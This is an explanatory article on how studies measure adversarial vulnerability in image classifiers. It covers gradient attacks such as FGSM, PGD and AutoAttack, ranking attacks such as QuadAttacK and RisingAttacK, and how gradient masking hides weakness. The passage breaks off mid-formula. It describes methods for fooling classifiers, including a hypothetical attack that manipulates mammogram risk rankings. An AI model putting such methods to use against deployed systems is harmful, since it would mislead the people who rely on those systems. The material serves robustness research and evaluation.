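# How common adversarial vulnerabilities are in image classifiers, and how studies measure them

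## What a figure for adversarial vulnerability counts

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, such as a cat or a stop sign. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labeled examples. An adversarial vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone change the label a network gives a picture by making a small, deliberately chosen alteration, often one too slight for a person to notice. Some researchers study these vulnerabilities because they worry about attackers, while others want to learn how badly a network can fail or how much its processing of images differs from human vision.

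Published estimates of how common these vulnerabilities are vary widely. Depending on the study, they appear in nearly every image, in a few percent of tests, or in almost none of the possible small changes to a picture. These results are mostly compatible, because the studies count different things and give the attacker different amounts of information.

### From pixels to an adversarial example

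A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a color picture has three values, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Networks typically receive photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection, at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic, using weights it learned in training, and produces one score per class. A final step turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. Small changes to the pixels shift the probabilities, and the answer changes when a different class becomes the most probable.

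Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its true class and $f(x)$ for the network's answer. An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ for which

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists two other definitions, in which the network's answer for the changed image must differ either from its answer before the change or from the true class of the changed image. For an accurate network and a change too small to alter what the picture shows, all of these definitions nearly coincide. They differ more when a network makes many ordinary mistakes, because an image it already had wrong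 can count as a success for the attacker.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a general-purpose optimization routine to approximate the smallest change to an image that would produce a label of their choice. The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied, including AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time. AlexNet labeled a group of pictures "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

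Random noise was far less effective than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes left none of the answers correct, while random noise about 16 times as large left 51% correct, even though it made the digits hardly readable. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

They also tested examples built for one network on others, and the second network's error ranged from 2% to 87.1%. The attack did not cause all of that error. One heavily constrained classifier misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images and 21.1% of the same images after an attack built for a different network. Without the first figure, a reader might think the attack had modest success.

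*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), credits Biggio and co-authors with independently finding a similar method in 2013. It traces earlier cases to 2004, when researchers showed how to fool spam filters.

### How large a change the attacker may make

To limit a perturbation, a study needs a norm, a formula that reduces thousands of pixel changes to a single size. Two norms dominate:

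$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| , \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} .$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that the most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Ordinary image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With this budget, the attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image by up to 8 each, about 3% of the range, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

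An L2 budget instead limits the combined size of all the changes. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker could shift one value in a CIFAR-10 picture by half its range and leave the rest alone, or shift all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255. Converting between the norms depends on image size. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 picture and about 12 on an ImageNet picture.

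Researchers have to choose the budget themselves, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, allowed changes of 0.25 on MNIST, a quarter of the full range, because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, call a perturbation "imperceptible" if it fits their budgets, which go up to 0.09, or 23 steps out of 255. Their definition doesn't depend on whether viewers notice the change.

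Real attackers need not keep their changes to an image within any norm limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that norm-limited attacks are a poor match for real threats. They defend these attacks as a well-defined test, and think a network that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

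### Searching with the gradient

An attacker who has the network's weights can search for a perturbation far more efficiently than by guessing. Training uses a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives the true class $y$ of an image $x$ a low probability. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same calculation can show how the loss changes with each pixel value. These rates of change form the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which the attacker uses to alter the image in a way that increases the loss.

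Goodfellow and colleagues built a one-step attack on this idea, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big) .$$

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up if an increase raises the loss and down if a decrease does.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes matter using a single score that is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, it is about 96 times the size of an average weight. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be only about 1.7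 times the size of a weight. Real networks are not simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the attack to work. With the MNIST budget of 0.25, FGSM produced an error rate of 99.9% on a simple classifier and 89.4% on a stronger network.

FGSM reads the gradient once, at the original image, and trusts it for the whole step. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, its inventors meant it to be fast and did not mean it to find the smallest possible change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

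$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big) .$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest limit. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the budget is eight and each step is three. The value goes to 103, then 106, then 109, and the projection sets it back to 108. Implementations also keep every value within the valid range, which is 0 to 1 for rescaled pixels.

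Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, examined how reliable this search is. They started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of five example images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture rests on experiments and does not cover other kinds of attack. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

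### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

A threat model states what a study assumes about the attacker's knowledge, the changes the attacker may make, and the attacker's goal. Carlini and colleagues want every robustness claim to include one, because no experiment could disprove the claim without it.

Knowledge varies most. In a white-box attack the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, as FGSM and PGD require. In a black-box attack the attacker cannot see inside, and has two main ways to proceed:

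- A query attack sends images to the target and adjusts them according to its answers. Much depends on what comes back. As Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, explain, some services return a probability for every class and others only a label. With probabilities, the attacker can nudge the image, watch the numbers move and estimate the gradient. With labels alone, the attacker sees nothing until the answer flips, and needs many more queries.
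- A transfer attack starts from a different network, the surrogate model, which the attacker controls. The attacker builds adversarial examples on it with white-box methods and submits them to the target, hoping that they carry over.

Attackers rarely have white-box access outside the laboratory, but white-box attacks are the hardest test. Carlini and colleagues note that a network that withstands white-box attacks will also withstand black-box ones, but not necessarily the reverse. A black-box attack may have a low success rate only because the attacker knew too little about the network.

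The definition of the permitted change includes the norm, the budget and how the image reaches the network. An attacker who edits the image file controls every pixel, while one who puts a sticker on a sign has much less control because the camera, the weather and the viewing angle also affect the image.

An untargeted attack aims for any error, while a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class. To turn FGSM or PGD into a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired class and takes steps that lower the loss. Any targeted success is also an untargeted one, so under the same conditions the best possible targeted attack can never succeed more often than the best untargeted one. The extra difficulty may be slight, however. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks needed only modestly larger changes, and that the gap narrowed as image resolution rose.

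Because these assumptions affect the result so much, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, warns against any comparison of success rates across threat models. A comparison can still be useful if it takes the assumptions into account, but ranking two networks by success rates from different threat models is not very informative.

### Two metrics with different denominators

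Most studies report one of two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of a stated set of attempts that meet the attacker's goal. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly when attacked within the budget.

Take an invented experiment. A network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack then fools it on 810 of those 900. Several percentages describe this one result:

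| What the percentage measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate among correctly classified images | 810 / 900 | 90% |
| Attack success rate among all images | 810 / 1,000 | 81% |
| Error rate under attack | (810 + 100) / 1,000 | 91% |
| Robust accuracy | 90 / 1,000 | 9% |

The error rate of 91% includes the 100 images that the network had wrong before anyone attacked it. With the first denominator, the two main metrics are linked by

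$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}),$$

where clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network gets right. Here that is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

Because of this link, robust accuracy can also mislead. A classifier with 50% clean accuracy and a 10% attack success rate has 45% robust accuracy, while one with 95% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has 47.5%. The two robust accuracies are similar, although the attack success rate is five times as high for the second classifier.

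Studies use different denominators. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divide successful untargeted attacks by the number of correctly classified images, but successful targeted attacks by the number of all images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also divides by correctly classified images, while *Quantum Patches* (2026) divides by all images in the test set.

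When an attacker makes several attempts on each image, a study can count successes per image or per attempt. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, reports both a rate per sample, which counts a success if any attempt works, and a rate per attempt. Suppose the invented attacker had made five attempts on each of the 900 images, and exactly one had worked on each of the 810 images where the attack succeeded. The success rate would be 90% per image and 18% per attempt.

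Results at a single budget can also be misleading. Dong and colleagues found that changing the budget or the number of attack steps could reverse the ranking of two defenses, so they plotted accuracy across a range of budgets. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats the resulting curve as the main evaluation tool.

A study can also fix the success rate and report how large a change is needed to reach it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues set the rate at 90%. For one undefended network that classified 400-by-400-pixel photographs of seeds, they needed a mean squared change of $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$, or a typical shift of about a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Saving the picture as an ordinary file would round most of that change away, so the result is better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of what an attacker could do with an uploaded file.

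### Networks, images, perturbations and deployed systems

The denominators above all count images or attempts on images. A claim that vulnerabilities are "common" may instead concern networks, perturbations or whole products.

If a network counts as vulnerable when a single image fools it, practically every undefended network is vulnerable, so counting them is not very informative. Studies of many networks therefore compare how often each one is fooled. These rates can be extreme. Salvatore and colleagues describe an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

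That 0% is a share of images. An image counts as vulnerable if even one adversarial perturbation exists within the budget, however unusual.

Counting perturbations around one image can give a very different result. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows about $10^{3780}$ different images. If only one in $10^{100}$ of them fooled the network, nobody would ever find one by chance, but a deliberate search would still have about $10^{3680}$ to find. Probabilistic robustness measures this kind of rarity as the probability that a correct answer survives a random perturbation of a given size. It can be close to 100% for an image on which an attacker fools the network every time. Random testing is also unlikely to detect rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system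 that fails one time in a billion.

In a deployed system, other software may resize or compress the picture before it reaches the network, a car may compare several frames before it acts, and an online service may limit queries. An attack's success rate measured on the network alone leaves all of this out. A count of vulnerable products depends on which products the researchers picked and how much access they had.

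### Why a failed attack proves little

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no successful perturbation exists within the budget. Nobody can try $10^{3780}$ images, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that survive. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed on more images. In the invented experiment, the 810 images on which the attack fooled the classifier are certainly vulnerable, but the other 90 have survived only one attack, so the true robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to 9%.

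An attack can fail even when the network is not robust. The attacker may have used too few steps, a bad step size or code with a bug. Some defenses also cause gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples but does not remove them. PGD then fails, but a query or transfer attack may succeed because it does not need the target's gradient. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that a network that looks robust under a weak attack may still be easy to fool with a better one.

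Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack's success rate rises with the budget and eventually reaches 100%, because a large enough change can erase the picture altogether. If a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on the same network, the white-box attack is probably broken. They also recommend scoring several attacks image by image and counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Two attacks that each succeed on 500 of the 900 images might together succeed on 810. Even then the result is an estimate, because ruling out every perturbation within the budget takes a formal proof, and such a proof covers only the images the researchers checked.

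## Four widely used networks and the claim that vulnerabilities are more common than thought

In December 2023, three researchers at North Carolina State University presented QuadAttacK, a white-box attack on image classifiers, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They had tested it on four popular networks. The university's press release, *AI Networks Are More Vulnerable to Malicious Attacks Than Previously Thought*, described the work as an effort to find out how common adversarial vulnerabilities are and said they are "much more common than previously thought."

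QuadAttacK's experiments don't support the claim that vulnerabilities are more common than thought, because older attacks already succeeded on about 99% of attempts against the same four networks. QuadAttacK's advance was giving the attacker much finer control over a network's output.

### Choosing the whole ranking

A classifier scores every class, so its output ranks them all. An ordinary targeted attack controls only which class ranks first. An ordered top-K attack must put K chosen classes in the top K places, in a chosen order.

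*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. DeiT-S, one of the four networks, ranked "agama" first and "frilled lizard" second, with several other reptiles in its top 20. The attack had to alter the picture so that the top 20 became a list of unrelated classes in a set order, starting with sea cucumber, barrow, odometer and bloodhound and ending with garden spider. It succeeded on all four networks, using a different perturbation for each.

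Zhang and Wu introduced this kind of attack in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* (2020). The attacker's list cannot include the true class, so a successful top-5 attack pushes it down to sixth place or lower. With a single-class attack, the true class may drop only to second. An earlier version, *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (2019), lists pushing the true label into a "safe" zone of the ranking among its aims.

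Zhang and Wu built the attack in two ways. One extends the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small perturbation while penalizing any class that outscores the target. The other, adversarial distillation, starts with an invented set of probabilities in which the chosen classes rank highest in the intended order. It then alters the image until the network's probabilities are close to those.

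Both can undo progress they have already made. Suppose there are five classes, the attacker wants the ranking to begin 2, 3, 1, and the network currently ranks them 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are already in the right order, so the attacker only needs to move classes 4 and 5 below them. The extended C&W attack pushes class 4 down and the three targets up without regard to their order. Its next step might produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, which has the right classes on top but in the wrong order.

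### From a list of classes to a changed picture

Paniagua and colleagues instead wrote the order itself into the calculation. In the five-class example, with $\ell_i$ as the score of class $i$, the ranking begins 2, 3, 1 exactly when

$$\ell_2 > \ell_3, \quad \ell_3 > \ell_1, \quad \ell_1 > \ell_4, \quad \ell_1 > \ell_5 .$$

A matrix $D$ can hold all four conditions, with one row for each, so that together they become $D\,\ell > 0$. Its entries are:

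| Condition | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 beats class 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 3 beats class 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 1 beats class 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Class 1 beats class 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each row of $D$ subtracts one class's score from another's. If the scores for classes 1 to 5 are 1, 4, 3, 5 and 2, the network ranks the classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1, and multiplying the scores by $D$ gives 1, 2, −4 and −1. The two positive numbers mean that the targets are in order, while the negative ones mean that class 1 still scores lower than classes 4 and 5. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the matrix has 999 rows, however many targets are listed.

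The next step uses the way these networks are built. Most of the network, called the backbone, turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the features $z$. A final layer then computes the scores as weighted sums of the features, $\ell = Az + B$. The backbone is so nonlinear that finding the smallest suitable change to the pixels directly is very hard. The final layer is linear, so finding the smallest suitable change to the features is much easier:

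$$\min_{\hat z}\ \|\hat z - z\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(A\hat z + B) \ge 0.2 .$$

This problem minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints, so it is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. The 0.2 is a safety margin. An exponential function converts scores to probabilities, so a lead of 0.2 makes each class on the list about 22% more probable than the next.

The solution $\hat z$ describes features that would give the desired ranking, but the attacker still needs a picture that produces them. QuadAttacK moves the picture toward them with one step of backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients through a network:

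$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \gamma\, \nabla_\delta \big( \lambda \|\hat z - z\|_2 + \|\delta\| \big).$$

The first term in the parentheses draws the picture's features toward $\hat z$, and the second keeps the perturbation $\delta$ small. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and $\gamma$ is the step size. After clipping the pixels to their valid range, the method computes the new picture's features, solves a new quadratic program and takes another step. Most tests allowed 30 or 60 rounds.

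### How often the attack imposed its list

ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. ViT-B and DeiT-S are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and compare the patches with each other. Paniagua and colleagues used publicly available versions of all four, with standard ImageNet training and no added defense.

The researchers took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one per class, that all four networks classified correctly. For each value of K, they drew five random target lists per picture, for 5,000 attempts on each network. The attacker had full access to the weights. The attack was designed to keep its changes small, but there was no perturbation budget, so any altered picture that produced the target ranking counted as a success. The researchers reported afterward how large the changes were.

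These are the average success rates over the five lists:

| Length of list | Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 class (30 steps) | Extended C&W | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| | Adversarial distillation | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| | QuadAttacK | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| 5 classes (30 steps) | Extended C&W | 19.3% | 53.6% | 0% | 6.7% |
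| | Adversarial distillation | 83.2% | 90.4% | 24.5% | 46.4% |
| | QuadAttacK | 93.8% | 92.8% | 46.9% | 80.7% |
| 10 classes (60 steps) | Extended C&W | 0% | 13.9% | 0% | 0% |
| | Adversarial distillation | 10.0% | 51.1% | 0% | 5.3% |
| | QuadAttacK | 99.8% | 99.6% | 84.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 classes (60 steps) | Extended C&W | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Adversarial distillation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | QuadAttacK | 25.5% | 91.8% | 59.6% | 75.0% |

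On the two transformers, QuadAttacK did better with ten classes than with five only because it had twice as many steps. With 30 steps, its ten-class success rate was zero on ViT-B and 19.6% on DeiT-S. On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the ten-class rates with 30 steps were 95.8% and 98.9%, still above the five-class rates. The researchers also used a larger step size for the longer lists of classes on those two networks, which may have helped. With 20 classes, the older attacks never succeeded, while QuadAttacK's success rate varied widely between networks.

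Longer lists also required larger changes. The next table gives the average L2 length of QuadAttacK's successful perturbations, followed by the average largest change to any pixel value, in steps on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Length of list | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 class | 1.44; 3.6 steps | 1.26; 3.5 steps | 1.52; 4.3 steps | 1.08; 3.9 steps |
| 5 classes | 2.54; 7.4 steps | 2.28; 6.8 steps | 3.35; 6.8 steps | 2.71; 6.2 steps |
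| 10 classes | 5.06; 14.3 steps | 4.63; 12.7 steps | 5.08; 10.7 steps | 3.76; 9.1 steps |
| 20 classes | 7.74; 23.9 steps | 7.80; 23.2 steps | 8.65; 21.4 steps | 7.04; 18.1 steps |

In an image with 150,528 values, a change with an L2 length of 1.44 typically shifts each value by about one step on the 0–255 scale. For a single class on ResNet-50, the older attacks needed almost the same length, 1.53 and 1.48. For five classes, they needed 4.40 and 4.32, compared with 2.54 for QuadAttacK.

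QuadAttacK's largest pixel change averages less than the common budget of 8/255 for lists of one and five classes, but more for lists of ten and 20, so many of its successes with long lists would not have counted under that budget. A longer search can shrink the changes. When Paniagua and colleagues tried nine values of $\lambda$ for each ten-class list, with 60 steps per value, the average L2 length on ResNet-50 fell from 5.06 to 1.94 and the success rate stayed above 99%. The largest pixel change still averaged 11/255, which is over the budget.

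Comparing the methods by number of steps favors QuadAttacK, because each of its steps solves a quadratic program and so takes longer. On ResNet-50 it completed 2.47 steps per second, while adversarial distillation completed 32.02. QuadAttacK therefore needs about 12 seconds for 30 steps, while adversarial distillation can try nine values of $\lambda$ for 30 steps each in about eight. With five-class lists, that search succeeded 95.0% of the time and made smaller changes than QuadAttacK did in 30 steps, so the older method was at least as good for the time spent on this network. It was worse with ten-class lists, where it succeeded only 20.2% of the time even with nine searches of 60 steps.

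### Whether vulnerabilities proved more common

The single-class results are the ones that bear on how common vulnerabilities are, because they measure how often an attacker can make a network give a particular wrong answer. Across the four networks and 20,000 attempts, the rates correspond to 72 failures for the extended C&W attack, 70 for adversarial distillation and 100 for QuadAttacK. QuadAttacK, the new attack, found no more vulnerable pictures than the older two.

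A success rate near 100% would not have surprised specialists in 2023 either. Ten years earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Paniagua and colleagues open their abstract by calling the adversarial vulnerability of neural networks "well-known," and argue that the concern is "much more serious" than single-class attacks suggest. The press release presented this claim about severity as a claim about frequency.

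Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin similarly write in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that, based on experiments, this type of vulnerability seems to exist in all convolutional networks and to affect almost any image. Their survey appeared after QuadAttacK but looks back on more than a decade of research. Much of it covers attempts to prove that such weaknesses are unavoidable when inputs consist of many numbers.

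One of their illustrations uses points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, with the northern half in one class and the southern half in the other. A point's squared coordinates add up to 1, so the square of its height above or below the equator averages $1/n$. At most a fraction $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the points therefore lie farther than $n^{-1/4}$ from the equator. If $n$ is the number of values in an ImageNet picture, more than 99.7% of the points are within about 0.05 of the equator, where a small push can change their class. Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the argument doesn't prove anything about ImageNet, but it shows why theorists could expect vulnerability to be nearly universal.

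A narrower version of the press release's claim holds up: networks are more vulnerable to detailed manipulation than researchers could reasonably have concluded from earlier attacks. Methods before QuadAttacK usually failed on lists of more than ten classes, and the 2023 results showed that this was largely due to limits in the attacks.

Four networks are also too few to support a claim about neural networks in general. According to the press release, the researchers picked these four for their wide use in AI systems around the world. That makes them worth testing, but they aren't a representative sample, and none was trained to resist attack.

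Even results for the same network design may not carry over from one copy to another. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations ...*, reran QuadAttacK on a ResNet-50 from a different software library. With 20-class lists and 60 steps, the attack succeeded 83.4% of the time, compared with 25.5% in the first study. The new copy's weights probably explain part of the gap, but the researchers also started the attack from an unaltered picture instead of the slight random noise they had used before.

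In the press release, Wu also said that someone could make an AI system take a stop sign for a mailbox, a speed limit sign or a green light by using slightly different stickers. The study didn't test this attack, since its experiments used only image files. Paniagua and colleagues were more cautious in the paper, noting that their perturbations don't transfer easily from one network to another and that the need for full access makes the practical danger less serious.

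### The case for control as a deeper vulnerability

Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu argue that the ranking matters, even if the first answer is already easy to change, because some systems use more than the first answer. Search engines and recommendation services show people ranked lists, and they suggest that face unlocking, medical triage and content moderation can depend on whole rankings too. An attacker who controls only first place may also leave traces further down the ranking that a monitoring program could detect.

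The 2023 paper gives the example of a tool that reads mammograms and sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk, from "extremely high" to "none." An attacker who wants to delay a patient's treatment could replace "very high" with the sequence "moderate, low, minimal," which looks like an ordinary assessment. A cruder attack might produce "low, very high, minimal," which a doctor or a program checking the output would have reason to distrust, because neighboring risk levels should normally appear together.

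The experiments support only part of this argument. Paniagua and colleagues drew their target lists at random, and a plausibility check might catch a ranking that runs from sea cucumber to odometer. They did not run the attack against any detector or test it on a medical system, so their work leaves open whether orderly false rankings escape notice in practice.

There are about $10^{60}$ ways to choose and order 20 of the 999 wrong classes. Because the lists were random, QuadAttacK's 91.8% success rate on DenseNet-121 estimates the share of all those rankings that it can impose on a typical test picture. Nearly every possible top 20 can therefore be produced from an ordinary photograph by changes that average about 23 steps at the most altered pixel. A single-class attack could not have shown this, because it has only 999 possible outcomes.

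Even if an attacker can dictate more of a picture's class ranking, the number of vulnerable pictures does not increase, because each picture is counted only once.

### Later attacks on the ranking

The smallest change to a picture's features may not come from the smallest change to the picture. In 2025, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu introduced RisingAttacK, which looks for the smallest change in the pixels themselves. It approximates the whole network near the current picture with a linear function, using the Jacobian, a table of how fast each relevant score changes with each pixel value. It uses this table to find the pixel patterns that most affect the ranking, and solves a small quadratic program to determine how much of each to add. It then repeats the process from the altered picture.

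With 60 steps, RisingAttacK forced the network's top 30 classes to match a chosen list in 66.4% of attempts on ResNet-50, 40.7% on DenseNet-121, 95.3% on ViT-B and 51.5% on DeiT-B, a larger relative of DeiT-S. QuadAttacK succeeded in 20.8%, 0%, 32.7% and 6.4%, respectively. With 20-class lists on ResNet-50, both attacks succeeded about 83% of the time, but the largest pixel change averaged about 7/255 for RisingAttacK and 28/255 for QuadAttacK. On ResNet-50, at least, an attacker can therefore dictate the top 20 classes with changes that average within the usual 8/255 limit.

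The newer attack isn't always better. With five-class lists on ViT-B, it succeeded in 57.1% of attempts, compared with 99.8% for QuadAttacK. Lists of the classes that each network had ranked lowest for the original picture were no harder to target than random lists, though the researchers had expected them to be.

NC State University's *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, the press release for this work, again claimed more than the tests showed. It described RisingAttacK as effective against "all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems," but the experiments covered only four networks. Wu had said in 2023 that the group already had some potential solutions to such vulnerabilities, but in NC State University's *Rising to a New Challenge* (2025) he still named successful defense techniques as the next goal.

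Both attacks need the network's weights. In *GSBAK*, which Wu also co-authored, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested how much control is possible without them. Their query attack uses only the network's probabilities for all classes. It adds faint noise patterns to the picture, favors those that raise the probabilities of several target classes at once, and combines them into an estimate of the gradient. Once it finds a picture for which the network ranks the target classes highest, it searches for one closer to the original.

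The task was easier than the one QuadAttacK faced. The chosen classes had to fill the top places, but in any order, and there were at most four of them. The targets also came from the network's own top answers for another photograph, so they were combinations that a real picture can produce. On ResNet-50, with an L2 limit of 4, the success rates were:

| Number of target classes | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | 40,000 queries |
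|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 92.2% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 75.6% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 55.5% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 39.2% | 63.4% |

With a tighter L2 limit of 2, even attacks using 40,000 queries succeeded in only 69.9% of single-class attempts and 22.0% of four-class attempts. White-box attacks on a ResNet-50 had succeeded in nearly all single-class attempts after 30 steps, with an average L2 length of about 1.5. An outsider can therefore gain some control over the ranking, but each additional class makes the attack considerably harder. The attacker also needs a service that returns all its probabilities and allows tens of thousands of queries about one picture.

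## Defended networks tested again with stronger attacks

The four networks in the QuadAttacK study had no defense, and attacks on a single class almost always succeeded. Researchers have published hundreds of networks designed to resist attack, usually with a figure for robust accuracy, which depends on the attack as well as the network. A weak attack fails on most images, which makes vulnerabilities look rare.

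In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked 49 defended networks again to check how far weak attacks had distorted published results. For all but one network, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported.

### How a defense can hide the gradient

Gradient masking, which defeats PGD without removing the adversarial examples, can come from ordinary rounding. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the true class. With $\ell_i$ as the score of class $i$, that gradient is

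$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x \ell_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x \ell_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so the whole gradient is tiny. An L-infinity attack uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would stop it only because computers store numbers with limited precision. If the true class outscores all others by 200, each wrong class has a probability of at most about $10^{-87}$. The 32-bit numbers that networks normally use can't represent a value that small, so the computer stores a zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero, and PGD leaves the picture unchanged.

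Dividing every score by 100 would cut the lead to 2 and restore the gradient without changing the network's answers. Croce and Hein tried this kind of rescaling on a CIFAR-10 defense by Atzmon and co-authors. With the original scores, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD barely worked, but rescaling made PGD far more effective.

Even an improved version of PGD, run on the original scores, lowered accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67% under attack, so just 2% of the network's correct answers appeared vulnerable. Attacks that avoided the problem fooled the network on about half of those answers. The designers of this defense had reported a far more realistic robust accuracy of 43.17%.

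### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack. Its settings are the same for every network, so the result depends less on the tester's skill.

Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts PGD's step size during the search so that it starts wide and gradually concentrates on the most promising area. With a budget of 8/255, the first step is 16/255, the full width of the permitted range. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move, which gives the search some momentum. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check. After each halving, it returns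 to the best picture found so far.

The first APGD attack uses the cross-entropy loss. The second uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to resist masking, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{\ell_y - \max_{i \neq y} \ell_i}{\ell_{(1)} - \ell_{(3)}} ,$$

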